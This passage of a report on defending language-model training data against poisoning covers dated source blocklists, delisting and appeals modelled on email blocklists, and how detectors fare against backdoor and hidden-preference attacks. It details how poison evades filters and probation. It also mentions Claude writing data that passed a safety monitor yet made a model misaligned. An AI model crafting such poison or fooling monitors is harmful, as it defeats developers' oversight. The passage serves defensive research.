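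### Filtering again before each training run

A developer can filter the same dataset again whenever the list improves. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* removed from FineWeb-Edu every document from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8%. Many of the sites had allowed crawling when Common Crawl copied them, and the paper deliberately applied the newer rule to the older pages.

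A single present-day list makes sense for consent, because an owner who objects now may object to any use of the site's older pages. Using such a list for poisoning would repeat the mistake with the newspaper. The developer should use the newest available information but apply each entry only to the period it describes. For example, an investigation published in 2026 might show that a site had served poisoned content since 2024. The developer could then remove the site's pages from 2024 onward and keep the earlier ones.

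Rerunning the filter takes few resources, but listing a site after a model is trained can help only the next model, so the benefit depends on how often the developer trains. The developer also has to keep each page's address and crawl date with the document through every later step, and to keep an unfiltered copy of the data. Without that copy, correcting an entry can't bring back the good pages that an earlier version of the list removed.

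## Delisting: how a source gets off a list

A wrongly excluded site can be restored from an unfiltered copy of the data only after someone takes it off the list. Premise 4 of the argument for source exclusion assumes that such mistakes get corrected. On email blocklists, an entry can expire after a set time, someone can ask the operator to remove it, or the operator can review it without a request.

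A delisting process can fail by leaving a source on the list after it has reformed, or when it never did anything wrong, or by readmitting an abuser. If listings expire after a fixed time, innocent owners wait as long as guilty ones, and abusers can simply wait to be readmitted. If owners have to request removal, those who never learn of the listing get no help, and the process favors people with a strong motive to persist, who may be spammers. If the list's operator reviews the sites, it can overlook small ones, and it can clear an abuser who is behaving well at the time of the review.

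### The rules in RFC 6471

Lewis and Sergeant devote much of their guide, RFC 6471, to these problems. The guide records the consensus of the Anti-Spam Research Group, a forum for email specialists, but operators don't have to follow it.

Operators should publish their criteria for adding and removing entries, and must keep to them. Otherwise mail administrators can't judge whether a list suits them, and owners of listed sources don't know what to fix. Operators should also record why each entry exists and preferably make that record public, though they can leave out details that would help spammers, such as the decoy addresses used to catch them.

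Listings should be temporary, but the right period depends on the type of list. An automated list that detects spam quickly can use short periods, because a spammer who returns will be relisted soon. A list of domains owned by known bad actors can keep its entries for years. Operators should periodically review entries added by hand. Lewis and Sergeant suggest describing the expiry policy only in general terms, since abusers may exploit exact rules.

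Owners need a private way to request removal so that they don't have to argue their case in public. The operator must not use its own list to block these requests, because that would shut out the owners of listed sites. The operator should answer within two days and must answer within seven, unless it has already told the owner that more discussion won't help.

The criteria for leaving a list should resemble those for getting on it. If an operator lists a server because spammers can relay mail through it, closing the relay should be enough to get the server off the list.

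Many lists go further and remove any entry on request, "no questions asked". This corrects mistakes quickly and prevents many disputes. It carries little risk for a list that detects abuse quickly, because an abuser who gets removed will soon be listed again. The operator can also limit how often anyone can request removal.

### What the providers do

Li and colleagues reviewed 29 DNSBL providers and found that most remove entries automatically and also accept requests for early removal. The owner typically has to prove control of the address and explain the abuse. Providers penalize repeat listings by lengthening the wait or refusing early removal. In the researchers' own tests, servers were listed within minutes or hours, but automatic removal took much longer.

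| Provider | Time until automatic removal |
|---|---:|
| SpamCop | 3 days |
| Spamhaus, IP addresses | 7 days |
| Spamhaus, domains | 14 days |
| Senderscore | 10 days |
| Surriel | 14 days |
| Brukalai | 30 days |
| S5h | None; the researchers had to ask |

Six providers made early removal difficult. Gbudb offered no removal service, and Justspam refused to remove an address that was on any of 14 other popular lists, so a mistake on one of those lists could keep an address on Justspam's. UCEPROTECT, Spfbl and Backscatterer charged for early removal, in some cases up to $500.

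S5h accepted requests only from the listed address itself. This stops spammers from clearing a server they only relay mail through, but it also shuts out customers of a shared email service, who don't control the server. A blogger on a large platform would have the same problem if a developer accepted appeals only from the owner of the registered domain.

Penalties for repeat listings can also fall on innocent servers, since an outsider who can get a server listed once can do it again every week until the provider treats it as a repeat offender.

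### The quarrel over paid removal

RFC 6471 lets blocklist operators charge the people who use a list, but not the people on it. Chris Lewis (2010), who co-wrote the RFC, explained why on the research group's mailing list during discussion of a draft. He argued that a blocklist serves the people who receive mail and harms the reputation of people who never agreed to take part, so charging the people it lists is at least a conflict of interest. Neil Schwartzman (2011) added that charging a list's users motivates the operator to run it well. But an operator who charges for removal can earn money from a mistaken entry.

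UCEPROTECT opposed the rule. Its technical director, Claus von Wolfhausen (2011), wrote that the ban "clearly smells like an attempt to rule independent DNSBL's". He argued that the removal procedure taught careless owners "an unforgettable lesson" about security that free, immediate removal would not have. As evidence, he said that fixed addresses rarely returned to the list once removed. He responded to the concern that a paid operator might cheat by saying that an internet provider could use its own logs to expose false accusations, and that a list's users should judge its honesty for themselves.

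The claim about repeat listings would be more convincing if he had given figures or a comparison with a list that removes entries for free. Owners may have secured their servers because their mail was bouncing, whether or not they paid. A commenter on CircleID (2011) wrote that representatives of virtually every major DNSBL opposed UCEPROTECT in the debate. The final guide forbids charges for removal or "faster handling" and recommends that administrators avoid lists that charge such fees. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) called this perhaps the guide's most controversial advice.

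UCEPROTECT still sells early removal. Samuel Chenard, who runs an email security company, explains in the company's guide *UCEPROTECT blacklist removal* that the Level 1 list covers individual IP addresses. These entries expire free of charge seven days after the last detected abuse, so paying only shortens the wait. UCEPROTECT refuses early removal to the worst offenders.

That defense is weaker for Level 3, which covers every address on a provider's network. A network with a million addresses qualifies for listing if UCEPROTECT has recorded at least 500 incidents there in the past week. A customer who did nothing wrong can't end the listing and has to hope the provider deals with those who did. Customers can register for an exemption, which in 2021 cost from 25 Swiss francs for one month to 90 for two years.

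Several complaints that year concerned evidence as well as money. Sucuri's *UCEPROTECT Scam* describes how UCEPROTECT accused one of the security company's addresses of scanning or hacking other machines, and offered to remove it from the list early for 89 francs. Sucuri says the address could not have done this because it only receives requests. Sucuri was a party to the dispute, but UCEPROTECT had given the company no evidence to check.

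Bukauskas (2021) made another complaint in *UCEPROTECT DNSBL possibly abusive practice and RIPEStat Blacklist entries widget*, a discussion among European network operators. Bukauskas had opened UCEPROTECT's payment page to see how the exemption worked, and closed it without entering a card number. UCEPROTECT then listed his home IP address for "payment attempts with invalid credit cards". Esa Laitinen, who had defended the list because its entries expire free of charge, withdrew the defense.

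Laitinen still saw a case in principle for a small exemption fee. In a message that Worbs quoted, he wrote that a fee would motivate him to press his hosting company to fix its problems first. But a fee doesn't separate honest owners from abusers. An attacker who values a poisoning attempt at $10,000 would pay $100 to get a site readmitted, while the owner of the gardening site probably wouldn't.

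The dispute led RIPE NCC, the registry that assigns internet addresses in Europe, to review the blocklists that its lookup tool displays. Commenters on RIPEstat's *Project Blocklists 2021* (2021) asked the registry to favor lists that clearly define how long entries last and remove them automatically.

### Why operators distrust appeals

In June 2025, John Levine wrote to a network operators' mailing list that "everyone who's listed insists that it's a mistake" (Levine, 2025). Some are confused, some think the rules don't apply to them, and many lie. Real mistakes do happen, but list operators have trouble recognizing them among the false claims.

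The security company agreed with 98% of the firewall complaints that Liu and colleagues studied, which seems to contradict Levine's account. But those complaints came from customers who wanted to reach a blocked site, while Levine was writing about people who wanted to clear their own names, and was giving an impression rather than a count. A visitor has less reason to lie about a site than its owner does.

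If he is roughly right, even a careful reviewer will readmit many abusers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 appeals concern real mistakes, the other 950 come from abusers, and the reviewer judges 90% of cases correctly. The reviewer will then restore 45 innocent sites and 95 abusers, so about two thirds of the readmitted sites will be abusers.

Some listed parties go to court. E360 Insight, an Illinois company that sent marketing emails for other businesses, sued Spamhaus for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus, then based in Britain, disputed the American court's jurisdiction and later stopped defending the case. The court ruled for e360 by default in 2006, without deciding whether e360 had sent spam.

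The court awarded e360 the full sum its owner, David Linhardt, had claimed. Of this, $9.25 million was for business e360 had hoped to win from prospective customers, according to the trial court's later opinion, *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*. The court also barred Spamhaus from listing e360 or Linhardt, as John Leyden reported for The Register. On appeal, judges upheld the default ruling but canceled the damages and the ban, according to FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007). They wanted better evidence than Linhardt's sworn statement. Judge David Hamilton's opinion in the final appeal, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011), explains what happened to the amount.

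| Stage | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Default award, 2006 | $11,715,000 |
| E360's revised claim before trial | $135,173,577 |
| Its claim in the week before trial | $122,271,346 |
| Its claim in closing argument | $30,000,000 |
| Trial court's award, 2010 | $27,002 |
| Final award, 2011 | $3 |

The trial court found credible evidence of only three lost customers, who together had paid e360 about $27,000 a month. It awarded e360 one month of those payments for the lost contracts and one dollar for each of its other two claims. The appeals court rejected the $27,000 because it was revenue and e360 hadn't shown how much of it would have been profit, and reduced the award to one dollar for each of the three claims.

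Spamhaus (2011) called the result a victory, and the changing amounts support Levine's doubts about what listed parties say. But because of the default, no court tested the evidence for the listing. The case also shows that an operator may know little about a listing's effects. Hamilton pointed out that Spamhaus did not block email itself and gave its list away without recording who used it. If a training pipeline uses a list, the list's operator could likewise be unable to tell a site's owner which developers had excluded the site.

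### Appeals against exclusion from training data

No AI developer appears to notify sites it has excluded because of their reputation, or to hear appeals from them. The closest substitute is the UT1 blocklist, whose maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, accepts corrections by email. But developers who downloaded the list before a correction still have the old version. Developers' own corrections may not reach a list's maintainer either. When Penedo and colleagues corrected their copy of the RefinedWeb blocklist, this did not by itself change the lists of others using the same sources.

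OSCAR labels pages from listed adult sites instead of removing them, so a site owner who knew about the dataset could find the label, and a user could ignore it. Neither is possible with a developer's private list. RFC 6471 doesn't apply to private lists, although Lewis and Sergeant suggest that operators of such lists use it as a starting point.

Site owners can't easily tell whether their site has been excluded. Developers often filter pages after the crawl, so the crawler still visits and the site's logs look normal. Asking a chatbot about the site proves little, because the chatbot may find the site through a live search or have learned the same facts from copies elsewhere.

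Some site owners, including many who already block AI crawlers, would be glad to be left out of training data. So a developer who removes a site from a reputation blocklist should still check whether its owner objects to AI training.

The owners most likely to appeal are those who want to influence chatbots, such as companies that sell printers. The gardener may not know that training datasets exist, and so may not appeal. Some owners who do appeal will have been excluded by mistake, but so many others will have a commercial motive that a developer could face a worse form of Levine's problem.

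An appeal process can also help attackers if it reveals too much. Li and colleagues warn DNSBL operators not to reveal the contents of the emails that led to a listing, because attackers could use them to identify the decoys. Similarly, telling a site owner exactly which sentence a poison detector flagged would help an attacker write one that passes. A developer could safely disclose the date of the listing and a general reason, such as "spam" or "planted text", and share the details only with an independent reviewer.

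Fast delisting matters less for training data than for email, because a delisting affects only models trained later. An answer to a delisting request within two months may be as good as one within two days if it arrives before the developer finalizes the next dataset.

Wrongly readmitting a poisoner can also do more harm than wrongly excluding a harmless site. If a developer keeps out the gardening site for another year, the next model misses about 60 pages that a later model can still learn from. If the developer readmits a poisoner, the poison may install a backdoor that is hard to remove. This is a reason to delist sites more slowly than email blocklists do, except where the excluded site is one of the few sources on its subject.

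### Three ways to readmit a source

**Automatic expiry** needs no contact with owners and would eventually restore the gardening site even if nobody noticed the mistake. But it relies on detecting abusers again when they return. If a DNSBL catches a returning spammer within three hours and lists the address for seven days, the spammer can send mail less than 2% of the time.

Training filters may not catch a returning poisoner at all. Suppose that a developer excludes a hostile site for T training runs after each detection, then readmits it, and has a probability d of detecting it after each run that includes it. Over many runs, the share that includes the site is

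1 / (1 + dT)

If T is 4 and d is 0.9, the site gets into 22% of the runs. If d is 0.1 instead, it gets into 71%. An attacker can exploit expiry by renewing the domain and waiting, and can keep publishing poison the whole time if nobody examines the site before readmitting it. "No questions asked" removal would be worse, since the attacker wouldn't have to wait.

**Re-sampling** means examining some of a site's recent pages before readmitting it. This allows a reformed site to be judged on what it publishes now, and it corrects mistaken listings without an appeal. Reviewers can examine all 60 pages of a typical small site, but large sites are harder to check. If 250 of a forum's 100,000 pages are poisoned, a random sample of 100 pages has a 78% chance of containing none of them. Reviewers would need to sample about 1,200 pages for a 95% chance of including at least one, and they would still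 have to recognize the poison.

An attacker could clean up the site for the check and restore the poison before the next crawl. The developer can prevent this by sampling the same snapshot that will go into training and repeating the check for each later snapshot. The attacker could then only hide a few poisoned pages among many good ones or write poison that reviewers don't recognize. Re-sampling requires recent pages, so a developer with its own crawler has to keep visiting excluded sites.

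**Probation** means readmitting a source but using only part of its text at first, perhaps a random tenth of its pages. The developer uses more if later checks find nothing wrong. Probation limits the damage if the source is still poisoned, particularly when the harm depends on the fraction of training data that is poisoned. It works less well against attacks that need a fixed number of documents. If a source has 5,000 poisoned pages, a tenth of them is still 500, twice the number that was enough in Souly's experiments.

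The attacker can cancel out the reduced weight by publishing ten times as many pages, unless the developer caps the number of pages per source. With a cap of 50, the attacker would need five sources on probation to place 250 documents, so the developer should also cap the total from all sources on probation. A patient attacker could instead publish only good pages until probation ends, so the developer has reason to keep sampling a site after it regains full weight.

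Probation hurts an innocent small site more than an innocent large one. A tenth of the gardening site is six pages, and a random choice might leave out the only article about a rare apple variety. For a site that small, a reviewer could check every page and readmit all the good ones immediately.

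## Detecting poison document by document

A reviewer who checks every page of a small site before readmitting it still has to recognize poison. A whole crawl can have a billion pages, too many for people to read, so developers have to rely on software. How well the software works depends on what they know in advance. To remove a known subject, such as the biology of dangerous viruses, they can collect examples and train a filter on them. They have no examples of unknown tampering, and the attacker may have written the text to get past the filter.

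### What each kind of detector can see

The simplest detectors are rules about banned words or layout, but a developer can't ban a trigger word they have never heard of. A program can help by comparing how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one, then flagging documents that contain words unusually common in the suspect one. This can find an invented word that recurs in hundreds of documents, but not poison made of ordinary words used at ordinary rates.

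Perplexity filters measure how surprising a document is to an existing language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave each token after processing the ones before it. Random characters score very high. But the formula averages over the document, so a short passage of them can have little effect on the score of a long page. Suppose ordinary text has a perplexity of 12 and random tokens one of 20,000. A page of 1,000 tokens, 50 of them random, scores about 17, which a page full of chemical names could also reach. Scoring the page in small chunks would expose the 50 tokens, but not a fluent recommendation of a printer, because nothing in it is surprising.

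Quality classifiers give well-written falsehoods good scores. They also rate each page as a whole, so planted comments passed them about as often as ordinary comments did.

A language-model judge receives a document with instructions about what to look for and returns a verdict. It can respond to meaning, so it can flag a slanted claim or a harmful instruction that contains no unusual words. It is also the most expensive detector to run, and it can only flag what is in the text.

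Other detectors convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They then look for documents whose embeddings are far from all the others, or for a small group that stands apart. This approach relies on most of the data being clean and the poison being unusual, but harmless documents can be unusual too, such as a poem in a rare dialect.

Rewriting every document does not require deciding which ones are poisoned, so it works the same way on a page that no detector would flag. However, it also changes all the good text. In the test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed random characters but left most planted opinions.

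### Filtering out a known subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train an open model that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons by filtering documents out of its training data. The text they removed was mostly legitimate science, not poison, but the work is a good test of how well a document filter can perform when its target is clear.

A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from 24,453 scientific papers that experts had already selected as relevant. The first stage of the filter searched every document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. In the full version, a classifier then decided which of the remaining documents to remove.

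In tests, the term list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. More than a third of the test documents were relevant, so precision on ordinary web pages was probably much lower. In the main training set of 410 million documents, the list flagged 8.42%, or about 35 million. When the team also required a classifier score of at least 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the set. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents the list flagged were harmless.

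Removing all of them did little measurable damage. The table compares models with 6.9 billion parameters. Guessing would score 25% on the biology test.

| Filter | Biology questions answered correctly | Average on general tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list only | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list and classifier | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models also resisted later attempts to teach them the subject with 305 million tokens of relevant text, but they could still use such information when it appeared in a prompt.

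The two-stage filter used 0.83% as much computing as training the model did. It used so little mainly because the first stage, which itself needs little computing, passed only a twelfth of the documents to the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues use the standard approximation that processing a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six. A judge as large as the model in training would therefore add a third to the computing if it processed the whole dataset, and a judge a tenth of that size would add about 3%.

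This success doesn't carry over easily to tampering. A filter that misses 2% of the papers on a specialized subject leaves a model with little to learn from, but 2% of a large poisoning attack can still be enough to install a backdoor. The filter also needed labeled examples, which don't exist for an attack that nobody has seen. The collection it used and the accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make.

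O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. Many poisoning attacks are meant to give a model a general tendency, such as favoring one company.

### Tampering that detectors caught

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned training data so that a dataset's owner could prove that someone had trained a model on it. With less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned, models of up to 1.4 billion parameters learned a secret response to a secret prompt. The secret prompt and response did not appear in the training data, so a search for them would have found nothing.

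A standard quality classifier from Nvidia marked every poisoned text as low quality. The texts were jumbles of unrelated words, and the researchers had made no attempt to disguise them. They don't report how much ordinary text the classifier also marks as low quality, but that hardly matters to developers who already discard low-scoring text. The Olmo 3 team, for example, discarded the 40% of pages with the lowest quality scores, which might remove this kind of poison without an extra filter.

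Bouaziz and colleagues also recommend a perplexity filter, but they offer little evidence for it. The poisoned texts had an average perplexity of 8.6. Taken literally, that is low, equivalent to choosing among about nine equally likely tokens each time. But the figure may be a logarithm, and they give no score for clean text to compare it with.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on several earlier attacks before trying their own. The attacks poisoned fine-tuning data, which usually consist of questions and answers. The researchers adapted the detectors in advance to every attack except the one with a trigger word.

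| Poisoned data | Caught by word counts | Clean examples flagged | Caught by judge | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| An invented trigger word | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Facts that lead a model to imitate Hitler | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Questions about Israeli dishes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two codes hidden in multiple-choice answers | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

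The judge did very well here, and some of its errors on the first attack were useful because the examples it flagged were harmful in other ways. But on a clean dataset, the judge flagged 7.8% of the examples and the word counts flagged 3.6%.

### Tampering that got through

The same detectors failed against the new attack. A model that favored a particular subject generated the poisoned data, which consisted of short, ordinary answers to ordinary questions, such as a definition of a software interface. Other models trained on these answers came to favor the subject too. The researchers used four subjects (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom) and measured success by asking 50 versions of "name your favorite" and counting how often the model named the subject. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

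The judge caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, even though its instructions explained the attack and named the subject. Word counts caught 4.1% to 5.4%, hardly more than the share of clean examples they flagged. One of the judge's few catches was a list of party supplies in the United Kingdom dataset, apparently removed because it included "bin liners", the British term for trash bags. Most of the poisoned answers lacked even a clue like that. The poisoned answers had also already passed a similar judge when the researchers prepared the data, which must have lowered the catch rate.

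The attack survived 11 data-level defenses, including a comparison baseline that removed a random tenth of the examples. For some of these defenses, the table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini, one of the models, named the subject.

| Defense | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random tenth removed | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge told how the attack worked | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
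| Outliers among embeddings removed (spectral signatures) | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Every answer paraphrased | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

The classifier did stop the Stalin attack completely, but it had trained on examples of the same four attacks, which no real developer would have. Paraphrasing cut the figures for three of the four attacks by more than half in this model, though Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal. It did less in the larger GPT-4.1, where the Reagan figure fell from 80% to 60%. Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so some of these differences are probably noise, including the apparent rise for the United Kingdom.

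The experiment also differs from a web crawl because it concerned fine-tuning and every example in the main datasets was poisoned. An outlier detector has little chance there because it has no clean majority to compare the poison with, and removing 5% of such a dataset leaves the rest entirely poisoned. In a backdoor version, half the dataset was clean, and the poison also survived the judge and paraphrasing.

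More importantly, the attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. In a further test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so an attacker who controls a millionth of a crawl might achieve nothing with this method. The result still counts against judges, because they examine each example separately and don't need most of the data to be clean.

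In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested detectors on a more realistic mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean examples. Their attack exploits user-contributed training data to make the finished model reveal other users' questions. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of contributed questions that an attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4%.

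They tried three anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal text looks like and flag the examples that differ most from it. They ran each detector on the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together, and added a language-model judge as a tenth setting. Five of the ten settings found no poisoned examples. The best, which looked only at answers, caught 39% of the poisoned examples, but 63% of what it flagged was clean. The judge caught 4%, and fewer than 2% of its flags were correct.

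Another setting appears to have caught 40% of the poisoned questions, but its other scores imply that this was only two of the five distinct ones left after Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicates. If so, the poisoned examples repeated a few questions many times, and counting repeats might have worked better than any of the ten settings.

Being able to test text against the detector also helps an attacker evade it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues report that Claude, given enough attempts, wrote training data that passed a safety monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

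### Examples that do harm only in company

All of these detectors look for something wrong with the poisoned text. A developer could instead train a small model on a suspicious batch and check how the model behaves. *Homeopathic Learning* shows that this test can give false reassurance. In its experiments, poisoned examples that did little or nothing on their own created a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind.

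The German-language backdoor is the clearest case. The 5,000 poisoned examples were lists of numbers with no German words, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, the model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that contained the trigger and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture took did not have this effect. The same pattern appeared with other behaviors and in a small image classifier.

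| Behavior when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples alone | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads a marked digit as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The likely explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The trigger always appears together with the task (continuing a list of numbers), so training can link the hidden behavior to either one, and it tends to choose the task. Clean examples show the same task without the trigger or the behavior. That leaves the trigger as the only consistent sign. The paper expresses this in a simple regression model, where L is the strength of the backdoor from 0 to 1:

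L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03. This is consistent with the experiment, in which the model produced no German when general instruction data replaced the clean lists.

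A developer who tests a batch should therefore mix it with clean text of the same type first. This is easy enough with a fine-tuning dataset but much harder with a crawl, where the developer doesn't know which pages belong together. However, a crawl contains ordinary pages of almost every type, so it may often include the right clean text already. It is unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining, because the language experiments only involved fine-tuning two small models. Removing the trigger from the examples eliminated the German backdoor, which suggests that developers could instead standardize features that mark where text came from, such as templates and labels. The researchers propose this defense but didn't test it.

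### False alarms in a billion documents

Even a very accurate detector has trouble with attacks that need few documents. Suppose that a dataset of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that sufficed for Souly and colleagues. The detector catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It then catches 247 or 248 and misses two or three, which is far too few for that backdoor. But it also flags about a million clean documents. In general, the poisoned share of the flagged documents is

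r·P / (r·P + f·(N − P))

where N is the number of documents, P the number of poisoned ones, r the detection rate and f the false positive rate. In this example, about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. If a person spent one minute on each, reviewing them all would take nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about one in four million.

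Published detectors are far from that rate. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the stronger ones, which filters collections of captioned images. It compares examples across the whole collection, on the reasoning that a small amount of poison has to teach the same lesson repeatedly to have any effect. For instance, it looks for phrases that recur in the captions of otherwise dissimilar images. It also sets the amount to remove automatically, because a developer doesn't know how much poison there is.

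Across 19 versions of various attacks, the detection method removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19, the attack then succeeded at most 1% of the time. However, some attacks designed to evade the method got through, and it also removed data from collections that contained no poison.

The next table applies its rates, and those of the best detector in the crowdsourcing study, to the same billion documents. Both sets of rates come from other kinds of data, so the results show only the scale of the problem.

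| Detector | Poisoned documents left | Clean documents removed | Documents flagged for each poisoned one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assumed: 99% caught, 0.1% false positives | 2 or 3 | 1 million | 4,000 |
| TraceGuard: 98.4% and 5.4% | 4 | 54 million | 220,000 |
| Best crowdsourcing setting: 39% and 1.3% | 153 | 13 million | 130,000 |

A developer can discard all the flagged documents without reviewing them, and a million documents are only 0.1% of a billion. Length rules alone removed about 40% of the documents in Olmo 3's data, and O'Brien and colleagues discarded more than 8% of theirs with little effect on general ability. Even if no one has attacked the dataset, the developer loses little by discarding 0.1% of it as a precaution.

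For a large web dataset, this reply is right as long as the false alarms are spread thinly. They may not be, because detectors that look for odd text flag the same odd text every time. Suppose a tenth of the million false alarms are in a small language with only 400,000 pages in the crawl. The filter then removes a quarter of that language's pages, although the overall loss is still 0.1%. Security blogs that quote poisoned pages to explain them would also be at risk of removal.

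Discarding flagged documents is also a bigger loss when the dataset is small. A company with 5,040 fine-tuning examples would lose about 270 of them at TraceGuard's rate, and it may have paid people to write each one. Losses also grow if the developer runs many detectors. Twenty detectors, each aimed at a different attack and with a false positive rate of 0.1%, could together remove up to 2% of a crawl, or 20 million documents.

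The harder condition is that the detector must catch 99% of this attacker's documents. An average of 99% could mean that each poisoned document has a 1% chance of getting through, which would leave two or three of the 250. It could also mean that the detector catches 99 kinds of attack completely and misses one kind completely. An attacker who finds that kind gets all 250 documents through. The judge in the Phantom Transfer experiment caught every example of several older attacks but at most 5.8% of the new one. At that rate, the filter would discard a million clean documents and still leave about 235 of the 250 poisoned ones.

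When some of the flagged text is too valuable to discard, the developer can pass all of it to a slower detector, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A large judge that would be too expensive to run on a billion documents can process a million. Suppose that it recognizes 99% of the poison it receives, clears 99% of the clean documents, and makes its mistakes independently of the first detector. It would return about 990,000 clean documents to the dataset along with two or three poisoned ones, bringing the total number of poisoned documents to about five. If an attack needs 250, the recovered text is worth the small added risk. But if both detectors miss the same kind of poison, the second one adds no protection.

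## Source exclusion and document detection compared and combined

A source list and a text detector are less likely than two detectors to miss the same poison, because they use different evidence. A list can remove a fluent false article from a site with a bad history, and a detector can find gibberish in a comment on a site that would not belong on any sensible list. How much each method contributes depends on where the poison is.

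| Where the bad text is | Source exclusion | Document-level detection |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own domains | Catches every page on a listed domain and nothing on an unlisted one. Loses almost no good text. | Catches odd or repetitive text but little fluent text. Loses similar-looking pages across the crawl. |
| A domain bought from its previous owner | Catches the new pages if the entry starts on the date of the purchase. An undated entry also loses the old articles. | Works as on any other domain, and usually keeps the old articles. |
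| An outsider's text on a trusted site | Catches nothing unless the developer gives up the whole site. | Can catch a comment or edit, though the rest of the page may hide it. Loses the page if the filter can't remove a single passage. |
| A site whose owner cooperates | Catches everything once the owner announces it or someone finds it. An undated entry also loses real articles copied earlier. | Catches text with a strange layout but few invented facts or programming errors. Loses real pages with a similar layout. |
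| An ordinary unreliable site | Catches the text of listed content farms in bulk. Loses the accurate articles on mixed sites. | Catches clumsy text but few well-written falsehoods. Loses careful pages in an unusual style. |
| Cost for the whole crawl | Under 2% of the processing time in Olmo 3, plus the work of maintaining dated lists | 0.83% of the training compute for O'Brien's two-stage filter, or about 3% for a judge a tenth of the model's size |

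Fluent poisoned text can evade both methods if it is on a new domain or in a comment on a trusted site. Source exclusion can miss it because neither site has a bad record, and document detection can miss it because the text looks ordinary. But the developer still knows which pages came from the same site.

### Pooling weak evidence from one site

A page's address is useful even if nobody has rated the site, because it identifies other pages that probably have the same owner. Suppose a detector flags 30% of poisoned pages and 1% of clean ones. It is a poor filter when applied to each page separately, because it misses 70% of the poisoned pages and flags about 21 million clean ones in a snapshot of 2.1 billion pages. Counting the flags for each site works much better, but only for some sites.

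| Site | Poisoned pages | Expected flags | Expected flags if the site were clean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 pages | 50 | 15.1 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 pages | 1 | 50.3 | 50.0 |

The developer could exclude every 60-page site with eight or more flags. If the detector's errors on different pages are independent, this rule excludes about 99% of the sites with 50 poisoned pages and about one in six million clean sites. If all 33.6 million domains in the June 2026 snapshot had 60 pages, the rule would wrongly exclude about five of them.

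On the larger site, chance variation hides the single poisoned page. The number of flags on a clean site typically varies by about

√(n·f·(1 − f))

where n is the number of pages and f is the false positive rate. For 5,000 pages, that is about seven flags. Each poisoned page adds only 0.29 of a flag on average, so it would take about 73 of them to raise the count by three times the typical variation. An attacker could put 63 poisoned pages on each of four such sites, 252 in all, without making any of them stand out much.

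Spreading the poison across more domains also works when the sites are small. A 60-page site with ten poisoned pages has only about a 1% chance of getting eight flags. The attacker would then need 25 domains to place 250 poisoned pages, instead of five with 50 each. At the $10 per domain assumed earlier, the cost rises from $50 to $250, which is still low.

Pooling detector results across a site's pages also requires a detector that flags poison more often than clean text. In the Phantom Transfer experiment by Draganov and colleagues, a detector based on word counts flagged poisoned examples barely more often than clean ones. With a detector like that, even a thousand pages from one site would provide almost no evidence of whether the site was poisoned.

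### A real test of pooling

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) tested pooling on websites made up mostly of machine-written text. The statistical problem is similar to that of detecting poisoned text, though machine-written text isn't necessarily poisoned or even false. The study used Binoculars, an open program that scores how likely a passage is to come from a language model. Binoculars makes many mistakes on single pages.

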